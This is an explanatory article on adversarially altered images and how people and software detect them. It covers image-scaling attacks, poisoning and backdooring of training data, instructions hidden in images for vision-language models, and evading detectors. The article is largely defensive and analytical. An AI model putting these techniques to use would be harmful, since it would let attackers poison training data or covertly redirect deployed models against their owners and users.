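# How well people and software detect adversarially altered images

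## Altered images and how detection is measured

An adversarially altered image is a picture changed so that a machine-learning system makes errors on it, while a person sees little or nothing wrong. Attackers use such images to make a model give a wrong answer or to add misleading material to its training data. Defenders can look for the changes by eye or with software. How often either method succeeds depends a good deal on the kind of alteration and on what the viewer and the attacker each know.

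### What the model receives

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In an ordinary colour photograph, each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A 1920×1080 screenshot contains about 6.2 million such numbers. Every alteration changes some of these numbers, and the *perturbation* is the full set of pixel-by-pixel differences between the altered image and the original.

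Image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, usually accept only one image size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) gives the examples of VGG19 and ResNet, two standard neural networks that expect 224×224 pixels. Software therefore shrinks almost every photograph before passing it to the network. A picture of 2240×2240 pixels shrinks to one pixel for every hundred in the file.

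Resizing varies more among vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a Claude model on the standard resolution tier shrinks a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819 by default, while a model on the high-resolution tier keeps it at full size. Cohere gives a more extreme example, a 10,000×20,000 image that its software reduces to 1024×2048. OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 shrinks any image longer than 2,048 pixels, but its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra models keep an image's original dimensions by default, up to 65,535 pixels on a side, although a developer can choose a setting that fits the image into 512×512. Most vision systems still resize at least some images, but this can't be assumed of a particular model without checking.

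### Kinds of alteration

An adversarial alteration exploits a difference between how people and machines classify images. For example, an attacker might nudge the pixel values of a photograph that anyone would call a dog so that a classifier labels it a cat. Many altered images are not adversarial. Someone who brightens a dim holiday photograph changes nearly every pixel value, but wants people to see the result. An AI-generated picture has no original to alter, and it need not be an attack. OpenAI's documentation, for instance, shows how to generate a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The categories overlap because an attacker can start from an edited or generated picture. A test for whether an AI model made a picture therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with it.

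The most studied kind of altered image is the *adversarial example*, to which an attacker has added a small perturbation computed to cause errors in a particular model or similar models. The perturbation typically changes most of the pixels, each by a few levels on a 0–255 scale. A different network may classify the same image correctly.

In an *image-scaling attack*, the attacker changes the pixels that determine an image's shrunken version, so that the image turns into a different one when software shrinks it. The attacker starts with a *source image*, which a person should see, and a *target image*, which the model should receive. From these the attacker builds an *attack image*, which looks like the source at full size and like the target once shrunk. The attack can replace the entire shrunken picture (a *whole-image change*) or only a small area of it (a *local change*). A local change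 can, for instance, plant a black square in a training photograph so that a model learns to react to black squares.

Hidden instructions target vision-language models. The attacker adds text to an image that the model will read but a person will overlook, for example by using a colour close to the background or making the text appear only when the image is shrunk. The model may then treat the text as a command.

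Stickers and other visible patches can mislead models too, but their makers do not try to hide them.

These alterations differ in what the attacker must know. Computing an adversarial example takes some access to the model or a similar one. For a scaling attack, as Quiring and colleagues point out, the attacker needs to know only the shrinking method and the output size, and software libraries offer few combinations of the two. The network receives an ordinary picture of the wrong thing, so making networks robust to adversarial examples would not stop the attack.

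### Measuring the change

Researchers describe the size of a perturbation with a handful of formulas. Write $x_i$ for the $N$ numbers in the original image and $y_i$ for the corresponding numbers in the altered one. Two simple measures are the largest change to any single number, which mathematicians call the L-infinity distance, and the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a kind of average that gives extra weight to big differences:

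$$L_\infty = \max_i |y_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, turns the RMS change into decibels. With MSE (mean squared error) for the square of the RMS change, and 255 as the top of the pixel range,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}(255) - 10\log_{10}(\text{MSE}) = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

A higher PSNR means the images are more alike. Two identical images have an infinite PSNR, and doubling the RMS change lowers the PSNR by about 6 decibels (dB).

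Papers on adversarial examples often cap the change to any pixel value at 8 levels out of 255. The RMS change then cannot exceed 8 either, so the PSNR is at least 20 log₁₀(255/8), or 30.1 dB. The PSNR is that low only if every pixel value in the image changes by the full 8 levels.

A high PSNR does not guarantee that the largest change is small. Suppose an attacker leaves 99 pixels in every hundred alone and moves all three values of the remaining one by 80 levels. The RMS change is the square root of 0.01 × 80², or 8, so the PSNR is 30.1 dB, the same as if every value had moved by 8 levels, although the largest change is ten times as big. Scaling attacks also change a small share of pixels by large amounts, so a cap on the largest change describes them poorly. In tests by Quiring and colleagues, attack images with a whole-image change averaged about 23.5 dB against their source images, before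 any attempt to evade a detector, and those with a local change averaged about 43.7 dB.

PSNR treats every pixel in isolation. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and structure, and then averages over the windows. For one window in each image, with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ (how far the two windows vary together),

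$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1.

PSNR and SSIM can disagree sharply. In a mid-grey window with faint texture (mean 120, standard deviation 8), adding 8 to every pixel gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.998, because only the brightness changes. Adding or subtracting 8 at random gives the same PSNR, but the SSIM falls to about 0.74 because the noise obscures the texture. Whether either score matches what people see is a separate and difficult question.

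### Measuring the detector

A detector, whether a person or a program, looks at a mix of altered and clean images and flags some as altered. The *hit rate* is the share of altered images it flags. The *false alarm rate*, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of clean images it flags.

Both rates depend on a *threshold*. Detection software typically scores each image and flags those that fall on the suspicious side of the threshold. Quiring and colleagues used half of their images to set each threshold so that 1% of clean images would be flagged, then counted hits and false alarms on the other half. People also have a threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it the criterion, the least evidence an observer requires before answering yes. Instructions and incentives can shift it. A viewer just warned about tampered images may flag more images without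 being any better at telling altered images from clean ones.

A hit rate is nearly useless without a false alarm rate. If an observer sees 100 altered and 100 clean images and flags all 200, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%, and the observer has shown no ability to tell altered images from clean ones.

Psychologists separate that ability from the readiness to say "altered" with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

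$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. In this model, every image gives the observer some impression of wrongness, which varies randomly from image to image but is stronger on average for altered images. d′ is the distance between the averages for altered and unaltered images, in standard deviations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which a hit rate of 93.32% has a $z$ of 1.5 and a false alarm rate of 30.85% has a $z$ of −0.5, so d′ is 2.

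Because $z$ of 100% is infinite, d′ cannot be calculated directly for the observer who flags everything. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 100%. A common correction also gives 0, because it replaces 100 flags out of 100 with 99.5 out of 100 in both groups, which makes the two $z$ values equal. The table compares this observer with two others, whose rates come from Wixted's example about memory for faces.

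| Observer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of all answers correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 2 |
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 74% | about 2 |

The suspicious observer gets fewer answers right than the even-handed one but tells altered from unaltered images about equally well, because the two differ mainly in their threshold for calling an image altered. Real groups of observers also differ in this way. According to *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, fingerprint experts tend to answer that two prints differ, while novices tend to answer that they match, so raw scores would reflect both skill and a habit of favouring one answer.

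Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be misleading for software too. When a test contains equal numbers of clean and altered images, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of clean images correctly identified as clean. A program that labels every image clean therefore scores 50%. Quiring and colleagues report a 90% "detection rate" for their best method against local changes, but that figure is an accuracy of 89.81%. Combined with the method's false alarm rate of 1.07%, it implies a hit rate of about 81%. They also say that another family of methods catches at least three in four local attacks, but they base this on accuracies of around 76%. The hit rate for the better of the two methods in that family works out to about 54%.

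d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from both groups of images follow bell curves of equal width, and a plain yes-or-no test cannot show whether they do. One way round this is to plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Another is to show an altered and a clean image together and ask which is which. No threshold enters into that choice, so the share of correct answers serves well enough, with 50% as the guessing level. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 92% correct.

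All of these measures assume that the observer knows some images may be altered. Someone scrolling past a picture isn't wondering whether it was altered, so the relevant measure is whether they remark on anything at all, which a d′ from a laboratory task does not show.

### Attackers who know the detector

A *static attacker* makes attack images without taking the detector into account. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the detector works and adjusts the attack to it. Most published hit rates come from static attacks, which are easier to produce in bulk. These rates can be badly misleading. In experiments by Quiring and colleagues, the methods that did best against static attackers were the ones that adaptive attackers could get past.

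Testing against an adaptive attacker requires measuring more than the hit rate, because the changes that help an attack image escape the detector may also visibly degrade the image or weaken its effect on the model. Quiring and colleagues therefore also reported the PSNR between the attack image and its source, and the *attack success rate*, the share of attack images that have the intended effect on the model. If the hit rate falls to zero but the attack success rate falls too, evading the detector has made the attack less effective.

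Detection also differs from *prevention*, which means processing images so that an attack has no effect. To prevent scaling attacks, a system can use a shrinking method that gives every pixel equal weight. A developer who sends images to Claude can have the service reject an oversized file instead of shrinking it. Anthropic offers this option to keep pixel coordinates accurate, but it also removes one point at which a hidden picture could emerge. If the developer's own software then shrinks the file, the hidden picture could emerge there instead. Prevention does not reveal that an attack took place, so someone who wants to check a public collection of photographs before training on it, or to find out who has been sending attack images, needs a detector. The owner of a closed system whose resizing step nobody can change also needs one.

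## How an image-scaling attack works

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced image-scaling attacks with a 672×224-pixel picture of a sheep that became a picture of a wolf when shrunk to 224×224. A standard classifier labelled the sheep picture "white wolf" with 88.9% confidence. It gave an ordinary picture of the same wolf the same label and confidence, because the two inputs were practically identical after shrinking. When the researchers hid a cat in the sheep picture instead, the classifier's best guess was a lynx, at 13%, and it made the same poor guess about the plain cat picture.

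The same researchers attacked commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, none of which disclosed how it shrank images. They collected 935 photographs of subjects that did not resemble sheep and hid one picture of a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer for all 935. Azure returned several tags per image, which makes success harder to define, but it tagged more than 60% of the attack images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and three were working on a fix when the paper appeared. The tests are too old to show how these services handle images now.

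### Pixels that shrinking ignores

The attack is possible because common shrinking methods ignore most of the pixels in a large image or give them very little weight, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). To compute each pixel of the small image, the software places a small window, known as a kernel, over the large image and takes a weighted average of the few pixels under it. It then moves the window by a step equal to the *scaling ratio*, the size of the large image divided by the size of the small one. If the window is narrower than the step, the software skips the pixels between one position and the next.

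Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a window two pixels wide. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth pixels in the row, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six could hold anything without affecting the result. For a window of width $\sigma$ and a scaling ratio of $\beta$, both the same horizontally and vertically, the share $r$ of pixels that affect the small image is limited by

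$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

Image-scaling attacks exploit aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart can make a fine pattern look like a coarse one. Aliasing is why a finely striped shirt can produce broad shimmering bands on television. The attacker causes it deliberately by adding a pattern so fine that it looks like slight noise at full size, with a spacing that exactly matches the steps at which the shrinking software samples the image.

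### The optimisation problem

Write $S$ for the source image, $T$ for the target image and $\Delta$ for the perturbation, so that the attack image is $S + \Delta$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255$$

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the source, measured as the sum of squared pixel changes, that brings every pixel of the shrunken result within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target and keeps every value within the normal pixel range. Xiao and colleagues set the tolerance at 1% of that range, or about 2.5 levels. The problem doesn't involve a neural network, and because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, it is a quadratic programming problem that standard software can solve.

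The optimisation all but ensures that the model receives the target, but it doesn't ensure that people will overlook the change. *Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting these attacks, lists both as conditions for success. For some pairs of pictures, even the smallest change that works is large. The worst case that Xiao and colleagues describe is hiding a black target in a white source. The optimisation may then have no solution, and if it has one, people are likely to notice dark dots scattered over the white.

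### Why large ratios hide better

Suppose a system shrinks an 896×896 image to 224×224 by *nearest-neighbour* scaling, the simplest method, which copies one pixel and ignores those around it. The ratio is 4 in each direction, so the software reads 1 pixel in 16, or 50,176 out of 802,816. The attacker needs to change only those. If they change by 100 levels (root mean square), the figures for the whole image are

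$$\text{MSE} = \frac{100^2}{16} = 625, \qquad \text{RMS} = 25, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{25} \approx 20.2 \text{ dB}$$

With a source of 1792×1792 pixels, the ratio is 8 and the software reads 1 pixel in 64. The same change to those pixels gives an RMS change of 12.5 over the whole image and a PSNR of about 26.2 dB. For nearest-neighbour scaling in general, if the pixels that the software reads change by $c$ levels (again root mean square),

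$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{c} + 20\log_{10}\beta$$

Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds about 6 dB to the PSNR. Quiring and colleagues counted a PSNR above 25 dB as a strong match between attack image and source, and one below 15 dB as a failed attack. In their tests of two widely used software libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, the PSNR rose with the ratio and passed 25 dB for the larger images. An attacker who can choose the size of the source can take advantage of this by using a larger one.

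As the ratio grows, each altered pixel still changes by 100 levels, but it has more untouched pixels around it.

### Comparing the shrinking methods

*Bilinear* scaling averages up to four pixels, giving the closest ones the most weight. *Bicubic* scaling uses up to 16. *Area* scaling divides the large image into blocks and averages all the pixels in each block, weighting them equally. The table gives the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of three libraries in about 2019. It also gives the largest share of pixels that can affect the result in OpenCV and TensorFlow.

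| Method | Window width, OpenCV and TensorFlow | Share used at ratio 4 | Share used at ratio 8 | Window width, Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 × ratio |
| Bicubic | 4 | all | 1/4 | 4 × ratio |
| Area | equal to ratio | all | all | equal to ratio |

The more pixels a method uses, the more of them an attacker generally has to change. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV's bilinear scaling gives equal weight to four pixels out of every 16. To move their average by 100 levels with the least total change, an attacker has to change all four by 100, and the PSNR drops from 20.2 to 14.2 dB. With area scaling, all 16 pixels have to change by 100 levels, which lowers the PSNR to 8.1 dB. A larger source doesn't help, because the number of pixels to change grows with it. Quiring and colleagues got similar results with attacks designed specifically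 for area scaling. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB when the attack spread the change over each block and 6.7 dB when it concentrated the change in a few pixels. Both attacks overwrote much of the source image.

The shares in the table make bicubic scaling look safer than it is, because pixels near the edge of its window carry very little weight. Bilinear and bicubic scaling also lose their advantage at certain ratios. When the centre of the window falls exactly on a pixel, the neighbouring pixels get a weight of zero, and the software effectively performs nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring and colleagues found that this happened in TensorFlow at every whole-number ratio and in OpenCV at odd ones. So for TensorFlow's bilinear scaling, the PSNR in the example would be 20.2 dB after all.

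The name of a scaling method therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is safe. Bilinear scaling in Pillow, a third library, widens its window as the ratio grows, so the windows overlap and no pixels are skipped. Attacks could still control the shrunken picture in 87% of cases, but only through changes too large to hide. When the researchers allowed only small changes to most pixels, at ratios between 4 and 5, the success rate fell to 0% for Pillow's bilinear scaling and 0.83% for its bicubic scaling. Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling lacks this protection.

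It is less certain how many systems are vulnerable by default. Xiao and colleagues succeeded against the default method in all three machine-learning frameworks they tested, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that only some of the preprocessing methods on popular machine-learning platforms are vulnerable by default, and that switching on antialiasing, which smooths an image as it shrinks, removes the threat but lowers performance by a couple of percent. Vulnerability can also depend on which image library a framework uses. Xiao and colleagues ran Torch with OpenCV, whereas its successor, PyTorch, used Pillow. All of these findings concern software from 2020 or earlier, so developers have to check their own version and settings.

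### What the attacker must know

An attacker can often work out the shrinking method and output size without being told. Xiao and colleagues did so for the four cloud services by sending about 150 test images to each, which took a few minutes.

An attack image has to match the scaling method and output size that the target system uses. Each of those test images contained several hidden pictures, and each picture appeared only at its own combination of method and size. An attack image made for a 224×224 network will usually fail on a system that shrinks images to 299×299. Cropping, blurring or rotating an image before shrinking it can also spoil the attack, unless the attacker knows about the extra step and allows for it.

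The optimisation does not involve the model, so a single attack image can work on every model whose inputs go through the same resizing step. It can also fool people, because web browsers shrink images too. Xiao and colleagues reported that the hidden wolf could appear in mainstream browsers when a web page displayed the file at 224×224, so someone who looks only at thumbnails might see the target instead of the source.

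### Whole-image, overlay and local changes

The examples so far replace the entire shrunken picture with an unrelated one. In their 2023 work on detection, Quiring and colleagues also studied two weaker variants, which alter the source less.

In a *faint overlay*, the attacker blends the target into the shrunken source at low opacity. The picture that the model receives is

$$T' = \alpha T + (1-\alpha)\,\text{scale}(S)$$

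where $\alpha$ is the opacity, which the researchers set to 0.3. The attacker then has to move each pixel only 30% as far. In the 896×896 example, the pixels that the software reads change by 30 levels instead of 100, and the PSNR rises from 20.2 to 30.6 dB. A model that sees a photograph with a 30% ghost of something else may well still classify it correctly, so this variant is of more use for corrupting training data than for fooling a finished model.

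The researchers' local change was a black square that covered 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the shrunken image, or about 0.45%. If those pixels change by 100 levels in the same example, the PSNR over the whole image is 43.7 dB. That matches the average they measured for local changes, though partly by luck, because their images varied in size and shrinking method. Within the affected area, the dots are as strong and as closely spaced as in a whole-image change, so cropping the image to that area would again give a PSNR of 20.2 dB.

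### Concealing poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means tampering with the images a model learns from. It usually leaves visible marks, which a person checking the data might find. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested whether scaling attacks could hide these marks without making the poisoning less effective.

The researchers first planted a *backdoor*, a pattern that makes a model give an answer of the attacker's choice. They added a black square to the lower left corner of some training images and relabeled those images as one chosen class. A model trained on the data assigned almost any picture with the square to that class, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Altering 5% of the training images was enough for nearly perfect control. The success rate was the same when a scaling attack hid the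 square, whether in the training images or in the pictures later shown to the model. An attacker might hide the square during training and then put a visible one on a road sign, which doesn't require a scaling attack.

Training images with a hidden square still have wrong labels, so a reviewer who sees a ship labelled "frog" may become suspicious even if the image itself looks normal. The other method that Quiring and Rieck tested, *clean-label poisoning*, avoids this problem. To make a model mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a cat, the attacker blends a faint copy of the dog into many pictures of cats and keeps the label "cat". With a scaling attack, the dog appears only after the pictures are shrunk, so the reviewer sees ordinary cats with correct labels. The attacker can later submit the dog photograph unaltered. As with the hidden square, using a scaling attack did not reduce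 the success rate.

These experiments used a small network and 32×32-pixel images, which the researchers enlarged to 256×256 before hiding anything in them. The experiments are good evidence that hiding the poison does not weaken it, but they are a less realistic test of what a reviewer would notice, because enlarged images lack the fine detail of real photographs. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had no evidence of anyone poisoning public datasets in this way.

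### Hiding adversarial examples

A scaling attack can also hide a perturbation instead of a picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined scaling attacks with adversarial examples built by trial and error, in which an attacker submits thousands of variations of an image and watches how the model's answer changes. Their method concentrates each trial change in the pixels that remain after shrinking, so little of the perturbation is lost.

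The researchers tested the combined attack on 672×672 images that OpenCV shrank to 224×224. After 10,000 submissions, a standard attack that ignored the shrinking step succeeded on 33% of images within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The combined attack succeeded on 74%, and its typical perturbation was a quarter as large, adjusted for image size. These conditions suited the attack, because a ratio of 3 is one of the odd ratios at which OpenCV's bilinear scaling acts like nearest-neighbour scaling. Larger ratios also helped. On photographs of faces, under a looser limit, the success rate after 10,000 submissions was about 60% at a ratio of 3 and 90% at a ratio of 5. In a test on Tencent's commercial service with 3,000 submissions per image, the combined attack raised the success rate from 22% to 52%.

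The combination loses one of the main advantages of a scaling attack, because the attacker has to query a particular model and tailor the image to it. But the perturbation can be much smaller, since the model only has to receive a slightly altered version of the source rather than a different picture.

### The traces an attack leaves

An ordinary scaling attack leaves a grid of odd dots. At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, every fourth pixel in every fourth row may differ from its neighbours. The dots are almost invisible where the source and target pictures happen to match. They stand out most in smooth areas such as a clear sky or a white wall, and less in grass or gravel, where neighbouring pixels already differ a good deal. If the attack changes only one part of the picture, the dots appear only there. Quiring and Rieck noticed unusual noise around their hidden black squares,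 but thought that someone checking the images quickly would have trouble finding it.

The other trace appears in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Gradual changes in brightness lie at the centre of the spectrum and fine detail lies towards the edges. In most photographs the centre is by far the strongest part. The attacker's changes at the grid points, put together, form a small 224×224 picture, and the perturbation is this picture with its pixels spread apart and zeros in between. Spreading the pixels apart makes the picture's spectrum repeat, so copies of its strong centre appear at regular intervals, including in places where the spectrum of an ordinary photograph is weak.

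The positions of these peaks follow from the image sizes. For an output of $m' \times n'$ pixels and a spectrum centred at $(c_m, c_n)$, Quiring and colleagues derive peaks at

$$(c_m + k_1 m',\; c_n + k_2 n')$$

for whole numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ up to half the scaling ratio in either direction. In the 896×896 example, the peaks are 224 steps apart, and there are 15 of them besides the centre itself. Bilinear and bicubic scaling produce peaks in the same places, because the attacker still has to work on a grid. If the ratio is not a whole number, the spacing of the grid varies slightly and smaller peaks appear as well. Detection software can look for peaks at exactly these positions.

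Faint overlays and local changes still produce the peaks, though the peaks are weaker when the altered area is small. Gao and colleagues' attack images show no visible peaks, probably because an adversarial perturbation is much fainter than a hidden picture and lacks its broad areas of light and dark.

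## What "imperceptible" means

Papers about altered images often call the changes "imperceptible" or "invisible to humans". Authors use these words for at least four different claims, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Close | The pixel values differ little from the original's | Calculate a distance, such as the PSNR |
| Indistinguishable | A person who sees both images side by side cannot tell them apart | Ask people to compare them |
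| Unnoticed | A person with no original and no suspicion sees nothing odd | Show the altered image without a warning, then ask what the person noticed |
| Recognisable | A person still sees the same thing in the picture | Ask people what the picture shows |

An image can satisfy any of these claims and fail the next one in the table.

Images that are numerically close can be easy to tell apart. If an attacker turns one pixel white in an entirely black 224×224 image, the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(50,176), or about 47 dB. That is very high, but a person comparing the two images could point to the white dot. Capping how much any pixel can change doesn't rule out visible changes either. Brightening the left half of a plain mid-grey image by 8 levels stays within the usual cap, but on a typical screen that half gives off about 14% more light than before, and a line appears down the middle.

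A finding that people cannot tell an altered image from its original applies only to the size and screen used in the comparison. For example, Xiao and colleagues' sheep picture might look like the original at full size but like a wolf as a thumbnail. Zooming in can also reveal faint dots. People sometimes find unaltered photographs odd because of heavy compression or strange lighting, so they might find an altered image odd even if it looked identical to its original.

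An alteration can also go unnoticed because the result is a convincing picture of something else. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. A perturbation made it look more like a dog, even on long viewing. Someone who had never seen the original would have little reason to suspect tampering. The image was made as an illustration and was not used in the paper's experiment.

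A change that leaves an object recognisable is not necessarily imperceptible either. Drivers can see graffiti on a stop sign and still recognise the sign.

Some perturbations are too small for anyone to see. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the perturbation in the best-known adversarial example, a panda that a network labels a gibbon, is smaller than one level out of 255. A standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store such a small change, so an attacker who must send an ordinary image file needs a larger one.

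### Pixel distance and human judgement

Most papers on adversarial examples measure closeness with an $L_p$ norm. For a perturbation with values $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, the $L_p$ distance is the RMS change multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$. As $p$ grows, it approaches the largest single change, which is the $L_\infty$ distance. By convention, $L_0$ is the number of values that changed.

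None of these norms depends on where the changes are or what the picture shows. Moving noise from gravel to a clear sky, where it is easier to see, leaves every $L_p$ norm and the PSNR unchanged.

The norms can also be large when two pictures look alike. Suppose a picture has black and white vertical stripes, each eight pixels wide. Shifting it one pixel to the right flips one pixel in every eight between black and white, which gives a PSNR of 10 log₁₀ 8, or about 9 dB. Quiring and colleagues counted a scaling attack as a failure if the PSNR was below 15 dB, but few people would notice this shift even with both pictures in front of them. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations. It also describes the opposite case, in which removing a few important edges changes what people see while the norm stays small.

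Similarly, Goodfellow (2018) found in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that two different handwritten digits, such as a 7 and a 9, can be closer together under $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, concluded from a study with human participants that a small $L_p$ distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They tested only $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, so another measure might still have done better. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) extended the comparison to every value of $p$ and to three other kinds of measure: SSIM, the earth mover's distance (how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other), and a comparison of the images' representations inside a neural network.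 None of them matched people's ability to detect small changes, so reporting SSIM instead of PSNR does not solve the problem.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a more encouraging result for LPIPS, a measure that also compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. People viewed images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. How often they noticed the changes correlated well with LPIPS when the network was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding about neural networks, but the two studies tested somewhat different things. A measure might rank kinds of attack correctly on average and still predict poorly which small changes to a particular picture people will see.

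Other researchers have collected human judgements directly. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) presents a public database of people's ratings of how closely altered images resemble their originals, and uses it to test fifteen similarity measures. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used people's judgements instead of a norm to guide the search for an adversarial image.

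Pixel norms remain in use because, as Goodfellow notes, they are convenient to program and to study mathematically. Two papers from 2026, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, still use them to study attacks. A norm is a reasonable way to limit what an attacker may change, but the limit shouldn't be treated as evidence of what people can see.

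### Recognising altered digits

In an early experiment, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that a network would misread each one as a digit they had chosen (*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, 2015). The images measured 28×28 pixels, and the main version of the attack raised selected pixels to full brightness. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. If those 32 pixels were all black beforehand, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) would be about 13.9 dB.

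The researchers recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Pictures | Identified as a digit | Named as the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to about 14% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than about 14% changed | not stated | 71% |

In another test, the researchers varied how much each pixel changed. When the change was at most 70% of the full range, people named the digits about as accurately as they named unaltered ones.

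Papernot and colleagues concluded that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they did not ask participants whether anything looked odd. Someone who sees a 4 covered in white specks can still answer "4". The experiment shows that moderately altered digits remain recognisable, although the share of wrong answers roughly doubled, from about 5% to 10%. The three groups of participants add up to 461 people, not 349. This difference is unexplained, but some people may have taken part more than once.

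Later evidence suggests that people could see the changes. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 100 of the same altered digits to 200 new participants and asked which digit, other than the original, a machine had mistaken each image for. Of the participants kept for analysis, 89% did better than chance, which would hardly be possible if they couldn't see the added pixels.

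Even if people recognize an image correctly, it may have been altered. An attacker who wants to deceive only the machine has no need to stop people from reading a 4 as a 4.

### An untested claim of invisibility

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes an attack on vision-language models that use image scaling. The software repeatedly adjusts a perturbation based on the model's replies, to make instructions take effect once the image is shrunk. Zeeshan and Satti tested it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with two search methods, hill climbing and a genetic algorithm, and described the resulting changes as imperceptible.

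Their evidence for this is a normalised distance, which equals the RMS change divided by 255. The PSNR follows directly:

$$d = \frac{\text{RMS}}{255}, \qquad \text{PSNR} = -20\log_{10} d$$

The mean distance was 0.0693 for the genetic algorithm and 0.0847 for hill climbing, which are RMS changes of about 17.7 and 21.6 levels. The genetic algorithm's RMS change is more than twice what the usual cap of 8 levels on adversarial examples allows. Its PSNR of 23.2 dB is close to the average that Quiring and colleagues measured for scaling attacks that replace the whole picture.

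Dividing by 255 makes these changes look small, because a distance of 1 would mean that every pixel had gone from black to white or back. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 56 levels, which is ordinary contrast, replacing the whole photograph with its average colour would give a distance of 56/255, or 0.22. The largest distance Zeeshan and Satti report is also 0.22, and they describe a change of that size as hard to detect without close inspection.

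They also write that their changes are well below "perceptual thresholds", but they do not say what those thresholds are, and they did not show the images to human participants. The distances do not prove that people would notice the changes, and finding out would require a test with human viewers. Some of the images were as large as 4368×4368 pixels. Fine noise in an image that large might mostly average out when the image is shrunk to fit a screen, but it might be obvious at full size.

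The rest of the evaluation is also thin. It covers one model and 20 images, although each search method had 100 trials. The abstract gives an attack success rate of 84.5%, while the tables give 87% for hill climbing and 91% for the genetic algorithm. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Noticing and being influenced

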